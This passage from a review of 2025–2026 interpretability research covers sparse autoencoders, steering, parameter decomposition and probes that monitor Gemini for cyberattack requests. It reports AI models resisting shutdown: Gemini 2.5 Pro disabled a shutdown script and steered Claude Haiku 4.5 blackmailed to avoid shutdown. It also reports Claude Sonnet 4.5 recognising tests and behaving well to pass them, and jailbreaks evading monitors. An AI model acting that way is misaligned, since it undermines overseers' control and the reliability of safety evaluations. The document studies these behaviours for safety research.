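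The researchers calculated this for good and bad answers to the same prompts and ranked latents by the difference. In a model trained on wrong health information, using 35 pairs of answers, more of the top 100 latents could steer misalignment than of the 100 chosen by change in activity. The same was true for a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. The same latent ranked first in both models. It responds to heated political writing, and steering with it makes answers provocative and extreme. Few people would have suspected that it was a common cause of the two problems and trained a probe for it.

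The formula uses only the latents' directions, not the encoder, so a latent that fails to activate when it should does not affect the result. The SAE supplies a long list of candidate directions, most of which people can interpret.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined latents that became less active after training on bad advice. The latent whose activity fell most is normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Turning it back up reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Turning it down in the original model caused little misalignment, so it seems to protect against misalignment rather than cause it.

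OpenAI's models and SAE are private, but researchers outside OpenAI have since found something similar. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and steering an aligned model with a single latent made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Such content was not enough to cause misalignment by itself, because the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of a language model, also mattered.

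The same approach can show that a change is less interesting than it looked. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE on activations from a small Qwen model and from successive stages of its training on mathematics problems, so that each latent meant the same thing throughout. The latents that grew mostly concerned formatting, such as step breaks and the symbols around equations. Adding their directions to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Adding random directions did not have this effect, though the average difference between the two models' activations would have been a stronger baseline. But answers counted as correct only if they were in a particular format, and accuracy without that requirement changed much less. The short training had mainly taught the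 model to put its answers in the required format.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released its second large set of SAEs in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. Every layer has SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, mostly with about 16,000 or 262,000 latents. Four layers of each model also have residual stream SAEs with about a million latents. The two smallest sizes have cross-layer transcoders, and every model has crosscoders that cover four layers at once.

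Several of the changes address faults that researchers had found in the first set:

| Problem in the first Gemma Scope | Change in the second |
|---|---|
| Absorption | Nested training groups, as in Matryoshka SAEs |
| Latents active on a large share of tokens | An added penalty that removed all latents active more than 10% of the time |
| No model replies in the training data for chat SAEs | Further training on replies written by the Gemma chat models |
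| The same random seed throughout | Extra seeds for some SAEs, so that users can check stability |

The team also replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one that grows as the number of active latents rises above or falls below a target. They trained a few SAEs further to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that the team had deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs. The team still hopes the release will be useful to others, since outside researchers depended on large companies for SAEs of this size. McDougall and colleagues say they made Gemma Scope 2 in response to a surge of work on how models carry out complex, multi-step behaviour. They are interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour and in tracing large circuits, but are "less excited" about inventing new SAE designs.

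The evaluation still relies mostly on reconstruction, sparsity and automated description scores. As with the first Gemma Scope, the team leaves users the open problem of comparing SAEs with simple baselines on practical tasks. The paper also includes attribution graphs for one prompt on Gemma 3 1B, where cross-layer transcoders traced the same share of influence with fewer latents than separate transcoders for each layer. Skip connections helped both kinds, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 had found no clear benefit from them in such graphs.

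### Anthropic's notes of 2026

Anthropic made SAEs part of its routine safety work. The June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* describes the usual procedure. Researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important latents that are active in it, such as ones for distress or for awareness of being tested. They then use those latents as probes on other conversations or study them in attribution graphs.

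If an SAE has 50 active latents on each token, a 500-token reply gives 25,000 values to read, many of which concern syntax or particular words. Anthropic's fellows therefore averaged the residual stream over each turn (one message from the user or the model) and trained an SAE on the averages. The same reply then has about 50 active latents in total.

Researchers compared ordinary and turn-averaged SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B. In one example, the model claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's top latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, preferred the turn-averaged latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents, compared with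 95% with the ordinary ones, which often preserve specific words.

A natural baseline would be a language model that reads the conversation, which would presumably detect that 95 contains a 9. SAEs are more useful when a model represents something it does not write down, such as the possibility that it is being tested. The comparison of the two kinds of SAE does not measure their usefulness in such cases.

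The May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* returned to a problem from the AxBench debate, which is that the texts on which a latent is active are a poor guide to what it does. When asked for the colour of grass, Claude activated two similar latents for green, which came from a cross-layer transcoder rather than a sparse autoencoder. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The researchers found the difference by looking at which later latents each one influences. The first influenced latents for naming colours, while the second influenced latents for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software. Suppressing the second did change the answer when the question asked for green's code.

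To see whether this works more generally, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar latents and asked which in each group would change an answer. They scored the right latent's position from 0 (ranked first) to 1 (ranked last), so guessing would average 0.5. With only examples of the text that activates each latent, the score was 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the tokens each latent directly promotes gave 0.446, and adding the later latents as well gave 0.355. In a group of five, going from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right latent from an average position of about 2.8 to 2.4. Picking the right latent remained difficult even with all this information, and ten groups is a small sample.

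The researchers also tried the approach on latents related to desperation, using a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one of the candidate latents was connected to later latents for acting out of desperation rather than discussing it, and only that one made the model resort to blackmail. Anthropic presents both notes as preliminary.

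### The evidence across 138 studies

By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues had reviewed 138 studies of SAEs to ask why the studies disagreed so often about whether SAEs are useful. They did not count how often SAEs beat other methods, because the studies differed too much in their tasks, baselines and the information each method received. In 58 of the studies, researchers described latents as part of general work on SAEs, without applying them to a specific language task.

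In direct comparisons, how useful SAEs appear still depends heavily on the baseline. In a benchmark on making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, a difference-in-means direction scored 84.5 out of 100, against 42.3 for an SAE version of the same method and about 67 for prompting. SAEs were available for only five layers, which may explain part of the gap. In another study, researchers steered Gemma 2 2B with SAE latents to improve its judgements of whether film reviews were positive. Steering raised the F1 score from 45 to 82 with the weakest of four prompts but only from 86 to 89 with the best, so the best prompt without steering scored higher than the weakest prompt with it.

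Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that an edit can work for the wrong reason. Suppose a model's activation is (2, 0, 1) on one prompt and (0, 0, 0) on another, and its output is the sum of the second and third numbers. The third number then accounts for the whole difference in output. Copying the first activation's component along (1, 1, 0) into the second activation gives (1, 1, 0), and the output rises from 0 to 1, just as on the first prompt. But the third number is still 0. The output rose because the copied component, which came from a number that doesn't affect the output, changed the second number, which was 0 on both prompts. Steering alone can't rule out the same problem with OpenAI's persona latents, although their increased activity in the misaligned models makes them a more plausible explanation for the misalignment.

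In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when researchers already know what to detect, and trying ordinary directions before an SAE when they want to control a model's output. They consider SAEs more compelling when one set of latents can serve many questions or reveal something new, or when a study has shown them to be more efficient or precise. On discovery, they cite Peng and colleagues, whose paper is mainly an argument. Lamsiyah and colleagues also propose an experiment to test SAEs and ordinary directions with the same labels, amount of tuning and rules for when to intervene. Without such controls, they write, researchers cannot tell whether a gain comes from the dictionary or from the rest of the method.

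## Google DeepMind's turn to task-driven work, December 2025, and its critics

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of one method, sparse autoencoders. The team went much further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December, where it gave up its old aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and said it would judge its work, whatever the method, by results on practical tasks. Neel Nanda had already said in a July interview with Robert Wiblin that he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but thought it would help to identify most of the concepts a model uses, most of the time.

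### A goal, a proxy task and a deadline

The team ultimately wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, to turn out well. Nobody can experiment on AGI yet, so each project needs a substitute. Researchers first choose a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are in a test. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal, such as stopping a current model from behaving differently in tests.

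A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal, but even a good one can mislead them. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways their own proxy tasks could fail.

Researchers may also start from curiosity, but with a time limit, ideally two weeks. They then look for a proxy task that confirms what they think they have found, and should usually move on if they cannot find one. For example, researchers supervised by the team compared a model trained to reason step by step with its base model. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over a step. The researchers guessed that training had mainly taught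 the model when to backtrack rather than how. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The last rule is to try simple methods first, including methods that ignore a model's internals. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, so they did not investigate further. Confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model, since the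 research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted despite the same instruction.

The team accepts that much of this work is not mechanistic interpretability. Its scope now includes any research that tries to understand models or uses their internals.

### What the team learned from its SAE years

The team's main evidence for the new approach was its own experience. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could break any activation into readable parts. New designs lowered the reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful, or what a small improvement meant. Nanda (2025) made the same complaint about the first half of 2024 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post.

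The team learned much more from practical tasks, such as its test of SAE probes on harmful prompts. Like Peng and colleagues, it concluded that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. The team doubts it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence without such tasks, and believes it would have made much faster progress if it had used them from the start.

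This seems right, although early practical tests can also mislead. A team that had run only AxBench in 2023, with its poor labels and badly chosen latents, might have dropped SAEs before anyone used them to find OpenAI's persona latents.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The post opens with an example from Anthropic. According to the Google DeepMind team, Anthropic found in pre-release tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. When a group led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not beat it, though the Google DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would have expected them to make it easier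 to steer against such an abstract concept.

The 8% figure in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* comes from 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. The researchers steered against 14 directions. Ten were SAE latents with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. One, for example, was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

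Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misaligned actions reached 8% or 9% at most, and for most directions it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at 0%. The figure of 8% is therefore the result of the most effective attempts, and does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside a test. Results also varied between sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
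|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to act unethically | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

On the first two sets, even the steered model behaved no worse than its unsteered predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explained part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour and that the model had also really improved. The Google DeepMind team wrote that the tests "weren't measuring alignment", which overstates Anthropic's finding.

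Another possibility is that strong steering simply damages a model. In one scenario, the model had shared company secrets with students and had a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete them, but when researchers subtracted a vector for being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have made the model's reasoning worse. But steering against ten random SAE latents at the same strength as the chosen latents produced no misaligned actions, so general damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

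This control cannot rule out another explanation, which both companies mention. Suppose a vector is the average of one direction for awareness of tests and another for ethical behaviour. Subtracting it would make the model less suspicious and also less ethical, and the loss of ethics alone could cause the misbehaviour. A random latent would probably contain little of either direction, so the control would not reveal the problem. Both companies doubt that this happened. Anthropic points out that its prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, and that the chosen latents did not seem to represent ethics. A cleaner test would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when tested, which makes such a check possible.

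The case is also weak evidence that simple vectors steer better than SAE latents. Anthropic gave all the SAE directions the same length but did not standardise the vectors from prompt pairs, and it tuned the steering strengths informally. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour were an SAE latent for fake or suspicious content and the prompt-pair vector for fictional scenarios. The SAEs had also helped earlier by showing that four relevant latents became more active on these tests during training. Still, if the two methods steer equally well, simple vectors are preferable, because anyone can make one from two sentences, while SAEs take a lot of work to train.

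### Probes for monitoring Gemini

In a companion post, Google DeepMind suggested areas for this kind of research, including probes that monitor models in use and need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes that Google then deployed in Gemini. A probe reuses activations the model already produces, so it needs far less compute than having a second language model read every prompt.

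The main difficulty was the length of the prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attack can occupy just a few of them in the middle of a lot of code. A simple linear probe scores each token and takes the average. If ten tokens score 100 and the other 999,990 score 0, the average is 0.001. The usual attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but when trained on short prompts, it also missed most attacks hidden in long ones.

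Kramár and colleagues tried two ways around this. One uses several learned vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, and adds up the highest score that each gives to any token:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation on token j after a small neural network has processed it. The other method slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average at each position, and keeps the highest average. In the example above, the score would be 100 if the ten suspicious tokens were adjacent.

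| Classifier | False alarms on long, ordinary prompts | Attacks missed in long prompts | Newly written jailbreaks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Sliding-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

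The overall error combines nine measures and weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. Training directly on long prompts worked slightly better than the sliding window but cost 22 times as much. In these results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both had slightly lower overall errors than the best probes, although the paper in places describes the probes as better than the language models. The probes, however, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

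Combining the two methods gave a lower error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jailbreaks that disguise an attack as part of a story remained a serious problem for every method with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

None of these probes uses an SAE, but Kramár and colleagues trace the single-head attention probe to the study of 113 datasets, which used it as a stronger baseline against SAE probes. Joshua Engels, a lead author of that study, also worked on the Gemini probes. The results support the team's advice to begin with simple methods, but also show why simple methods are not always enough, since the simplest probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. Engels also lists later work on getting a general sense of how a model behaves in use or during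 training, for example by discovering unexpected behaviours and their causes.

### Ngo and Shah on curiosity

In the comments on the December post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to planning research around its expected impact. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If the most important discoveries come from people trying to uncover deep truths, requiring a link to a practical goal could rule out many of them at the start.

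The team had anticipated this objection and thought it might be right. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but agree that it needs some. They argue that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that the two-week mark is only a time to decide deliberately whether to continue.

The Sonnet 4.5 case gives Ngo's argument some support. The steering experiment began when someone in Lindsey's group wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey told the Google DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check, but not particularly helpful during research. The Google DeepMind team attributes his group's success partly to early access to new models and good judgement about which leads to follow, and expects most researchers to lack these advantages.

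Ngo's broader complaint, aimed mostly at other parts of AI safety, was that too much work mainly produced evidence to persuade politicians and companies, and that too much of the rest was engineering rather than science. Pragmatic interpretability might drift from engineering into persuasion. For example, a method for suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested could be used to convince officials that models are dangerous instead of to fix them.

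Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the paper on Gemini probes, replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work. He thinks that monitoring a model's written reasoning, or limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do, could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure in advance that these methods would work. Ngo thinks relying on such methods means hoping to get lucky, and worries that they can also do harm. He wants research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance that a solution works. Shah accepts that any approach might backfire, but expects engineering to reduce the risk substantially overall.

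They disagree about how much people need to understand AI to make it safe. The SAE results do little to settle that disagreement, but it helps explain why people drew different lessons from them. Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas of AI safety that seem reliably good, so for him an unsuccessful method is a reason to look for a better way to understand models, not to be less ambitious.

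### Do practical baselines select against understanding?

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, objects instead to judging studies of a model's internals by the same score as prompting, which takes less work. It argues that researchers who have to make this comparison will continue projects that beat the prompt, whether or not they learn anything about the model, and drop projects that reveal something true but only equal the prompt. Eventually, it warns, a better score will be the only kind of progress anyone recognises. The essay advises researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the score.

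Some of the team's work fits this description. The researchers stopped studying Gemini's resistance to shutdown once they could explain and prevent it with a prompt, so they did not learn how the network represented the conflict. The probes detect cyberattacks but do not reveal how Gemini recognises them. Neither is a failure if the aim is to solve the immediate problem, but a field that did only this kind of research would learn little about how models work.

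The team's main answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers can try to find a model's hidden goal or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. This weakens the objection, because researchers can choose a score that rewards understanding. Projects built on these tasks also have less need for baseline comparisons than projects that propose a new method.

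A correct prediction can still rest on a wrong explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) credits the pragmatic approach with addressing the weakness of measures such as reconstruction error, but warns that finding one circuit that reproduces a behaviour does not rule out other circuits for it in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) still treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate approaches, and lists the fidelity of proxy tasks among the field's open problems.

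### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the company's work on its 16-million-latent SAE, defended the older aim of understanding a model's mechanisms four days after Google DeepMind's post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compared simple tests of a model to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, where each test gives a little information and the overall picture can be wrong. He compared understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can reveal at once that several assumptions were false. This would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be scheming.

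Gao also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. AGI will probably differ a lot from current models, and a fix that nobody understands could fail without warning. A commenter added that using a detector to improve a model may train the model to evade it, and that deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

Gao thinks ambitious research can measure its progress without practical tasks. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and see how much worse the model performs. No existing method passes the strictest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room for improvement. But a high score would show only that an explanation is accurate, and the years of work on SAEs suggest that progress on a technical measure may not lead to anything useful.

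Another commenter doubted that "full understanding" was possible, because a capable model contains more detail than a person can take in. If the aim is only to answer particular questions more reliably, it is unclear how that aim differs from the pragmatic approach. The commenter still wanted research like Gao's to continue, partly because it may apply better to future systems.

### Weight-sparse models

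Gao's main evidence came from models that OpenAI trained to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

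The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many neurons and other small units as possible, by fixing each at its average value, while keeping the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the units in a circuit badly damaged performance, so those units were necessary for the task.

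The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. This description doesn't rely on an SAE or transcoder, so no part of the computation is left unexplained because of reconstruction error.

Understanding another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in ten. The model should therefore mistake some long nested lists for simple ones. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Google DeepMind's team accepts this kind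 of prediction as a test of understanding, but wants stronger reasons to study such small models, whose quirks may not carry over to large ones.

The approach has serious limits. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They had not managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Google DeepMind's team saw no sign that such methods would become efficient enough for leading models.

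OpenAI's researchers have tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each step. They hope to use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and each bridge works much like an SAE, so translation errors could become a problem again.

By July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) had extended the approach to individual weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models had understandable roles, which was not true of ordinary models. Gao had also suggested parameter decomposition, which breaks up the weights of an existing model, as a promising alternative.

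## Decomposing weights instead of activations, 2025 to 2026

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary network into parts, only a few of which the network needs on any one input. Weight-sparse training, by contrast, produces a new network that is easier to understand. Three papers developed parameter decomposition between January 2025 and May 2026. Lee Sharkey, the senior author of all three, had worked on early SAEs and led the 2025 survey that criticised them for breaking up a model's activations when the computation is in its weights.

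### Why start from the weights

A transcoder replaces part of a layer with a wider network of a different design. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes the transcoder's latents hard to connect to the model's own weights, and that the replacement may learn computations the original layer could not perform. Someone who finds an unwanted latent therefore does not know which weights to change to remove the associated behaviour. It is also hard to predict whether an explanation will hold on text unlike the text it came from.

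*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the first of the three papers, gives the extreme case of a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder can describe this layer more and more sparsely by using more latents, each for a narrower kind of input, even though the layer multiplies every input by the same matrix.

That paper came out in January 2025, the same month as AxBench and two months before Google DeepMind lowered the priority of its SAE research. It gives four reasons for trying something new: reconstruction error, absorption, the lack of a unique set of latents, and the failure of SAEs to explain why related latents point in similar directions. So faults that researchers had found in SAEs during 2024 prompted this research. Most of the studies in which SAEs lost to probes and prompts had not yet appeared.

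### Deciding which parts an input needs

The latest version of the method has four aims:

1. The parts add up to the network's weights.
2. The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the parts it does not need, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* illustrates the second and third aims with facts a model might store, such as Paris being the capital of France. On a prompt unrelated to France, it should be possible to remove that knowledge from the weights without making the model's answer worse.

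To keep the parts simple, the two later methods write each weight matrix W as a sum of "rank-one" matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads from a direction v and writes to a direction u. Given an input x, it outputs u multiplied by the dot product of x and v. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

For example, suppose the whole network is one matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), so it doubles the first number of its input and triples the second. The matrix can be split into parts A and B in the table below, or into A, P and Q, because P and Q add up to B.

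| Part | Reads | Writes | Output on the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| P | (1, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Q | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

On the input (1, 0), the correct output is (2, 0). If the network is split into A and B, it needs only A, because B outputs nothing. If it is split into A, P and Q, removing P and Q together also leaves the output correct, because their outputs cancel, so this test alone doesn't distinguish the two splits. But removing only P gives (2, −1), and removing only Q gives (2, 1), so all three parts are needed under the third aim. The split into A and B is therefore better under the second aim.

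### The first method: ranking parts by influence

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the January 2025 method, splits a network's weights into parts that are each as large as the whole network. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part influences the output, and keeps only the k parts with the most influence. It then trains those parts to reproduce the network's output by themselves. Other terms in the loss make all the parts add up to the original weights and penalise parts that need many rank-one matrices to describe.

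Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose correct parts they knew. One network represents five concepts in two dimensions, as in the toy models of superposition from 2022. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, could find at most two parts in it. APD found five, one for each concept. Their directions were almost exactly right, but their weights were about 11% too small, which resembles the shrinkage in SAEs. In another toy network, 50 neurons compute 100 simple functions. APD found a part for each function, although some parts also partly computed a second function.

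APD was not practical for anything much larger. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) lists three problems with it. Splitting a network into 10,000 parts would take as much memory as 10,000 copies of the network. The user has to choose k in advance, and even in toy networks only a narrow range of settings gave the right answer. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change to a part, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

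A badly chosen k had probably already caused one wrong result. In the network with 100 functions, APD had split the neurons' output matrix into roughly one part per function. Using the new method, researchers found that the whole matrix acts as a single unit, and they now think APD's result was mistaken.

Everyone who wrote the APD paper worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. By June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had moved to Goodfire, though Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work on the second method at Apollo. Goodfire took on this research without giving up SAEs, which it used in the classifiers it built for Rakuten.

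### The second method: removing parts at random

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) solves the memory problem by using rank-one parts. In the language model the team later decomposed, one part of an MLP matrix can be stored as 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix.

SPD also replaces the gradients and the fixed k. It trains small auxiliary networks to predict, for each part and each input, a number g between 0 and 1 that measures how much the model needs the part. During training, the method multiplies each part by

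m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays intact. A part with g = 0 can end up anywhere between intact and absent. The network must still produce its original output, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. The auxiliary networks can therefore safely predict a low g only when it makes no difference how much of the part is present. In the example above, setting g to zero for both P and Q would make the second output number m_P − m_Q, which is almost never the correct value of 0.

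SPD recovered the five concepts with weights within about 1% of the correct size. It also passed a test that APD had failed. The researchers inserted a two-dimensional matrix that leaves its input unchanged, and SPD used only two of the 20 parts available for it, the smallest number that can add up to the matrix. A transcoder could keep adding latents in this case.

### The third method: an adversary

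Random removal was too weak a test when the team moved on to language models. Suppose a network has 100 pairs of parts like P and Q, all acting on the same output. In each pair, one part adds 0.1 and the other subtracts 0.1. When the method weakens every part by a random amount, most of the errors cancel, and the total error is typically about 0.4. But if it removes only the parts that subtract, the error is 10. A decomposition can therefore have a low average error even though some combination of removals would ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found such combinations when they trained with random removal alone.

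Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps the random removals and adds an adversary, which adjusts the values of r step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then adjusts the parts and the predictions of g to reduce the error those values cause. The adversary cannot alter parts with g = 1, so it can increase the error only through parts that the method has labelled at least partly unnecessary.

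An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. In a model with superposition, many unused circuits each add a little noise to the output. The noise mostly cancels, but an adversary could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative on a particular text. In their evaluations, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, so that it can only exploit faults that recur.

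A rank-one part can sometimes hold two unrelated computations that the model never uses at the same time, and the penalty on g does not discourage this. VPD therefore adds a penalty on each part proportional to s log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of tokens on which the model needs that part. This expression is about 25 for one part needed on eight tokens, but totals about 19 for two parts needed on four tokens each, so separating the two computations lowers the loss.

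### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

Goodfire published the results of VPD in May 2026. The researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights on general text, then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those weights. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 parts per token.

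When the researchers kept only the parts with g above zero, the loss on next-token prediction rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. Gao and colleagues reported a corresponding figure of 10% for their SAE with 16 million latents, which replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD's parts cover every layer, but the two models are too different for a close comparison.

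The decomposition only partly meets the third aim. The researchers measured how far the adversary could push the model's predictions from the original ones, where 0 means identical. The difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts still matter a great deal. The researchers do not want complete robustness, because of the noise problem, but they expect that much more robustness is possible and do not know how much is enough.

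The researchers also trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLPs at once. With a similar number of active units, VPD increased the loss less than either kind of transcoder, and this held for all three ways of counting the units. But the comparison favoured VPD because it is trained to reproduce the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to reproduce the output of each MLP.

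When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones did better than VPD. Their performance depended on whether transcoders in later layers read the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows the results for per-layer transcoders.

| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested the other way |
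|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

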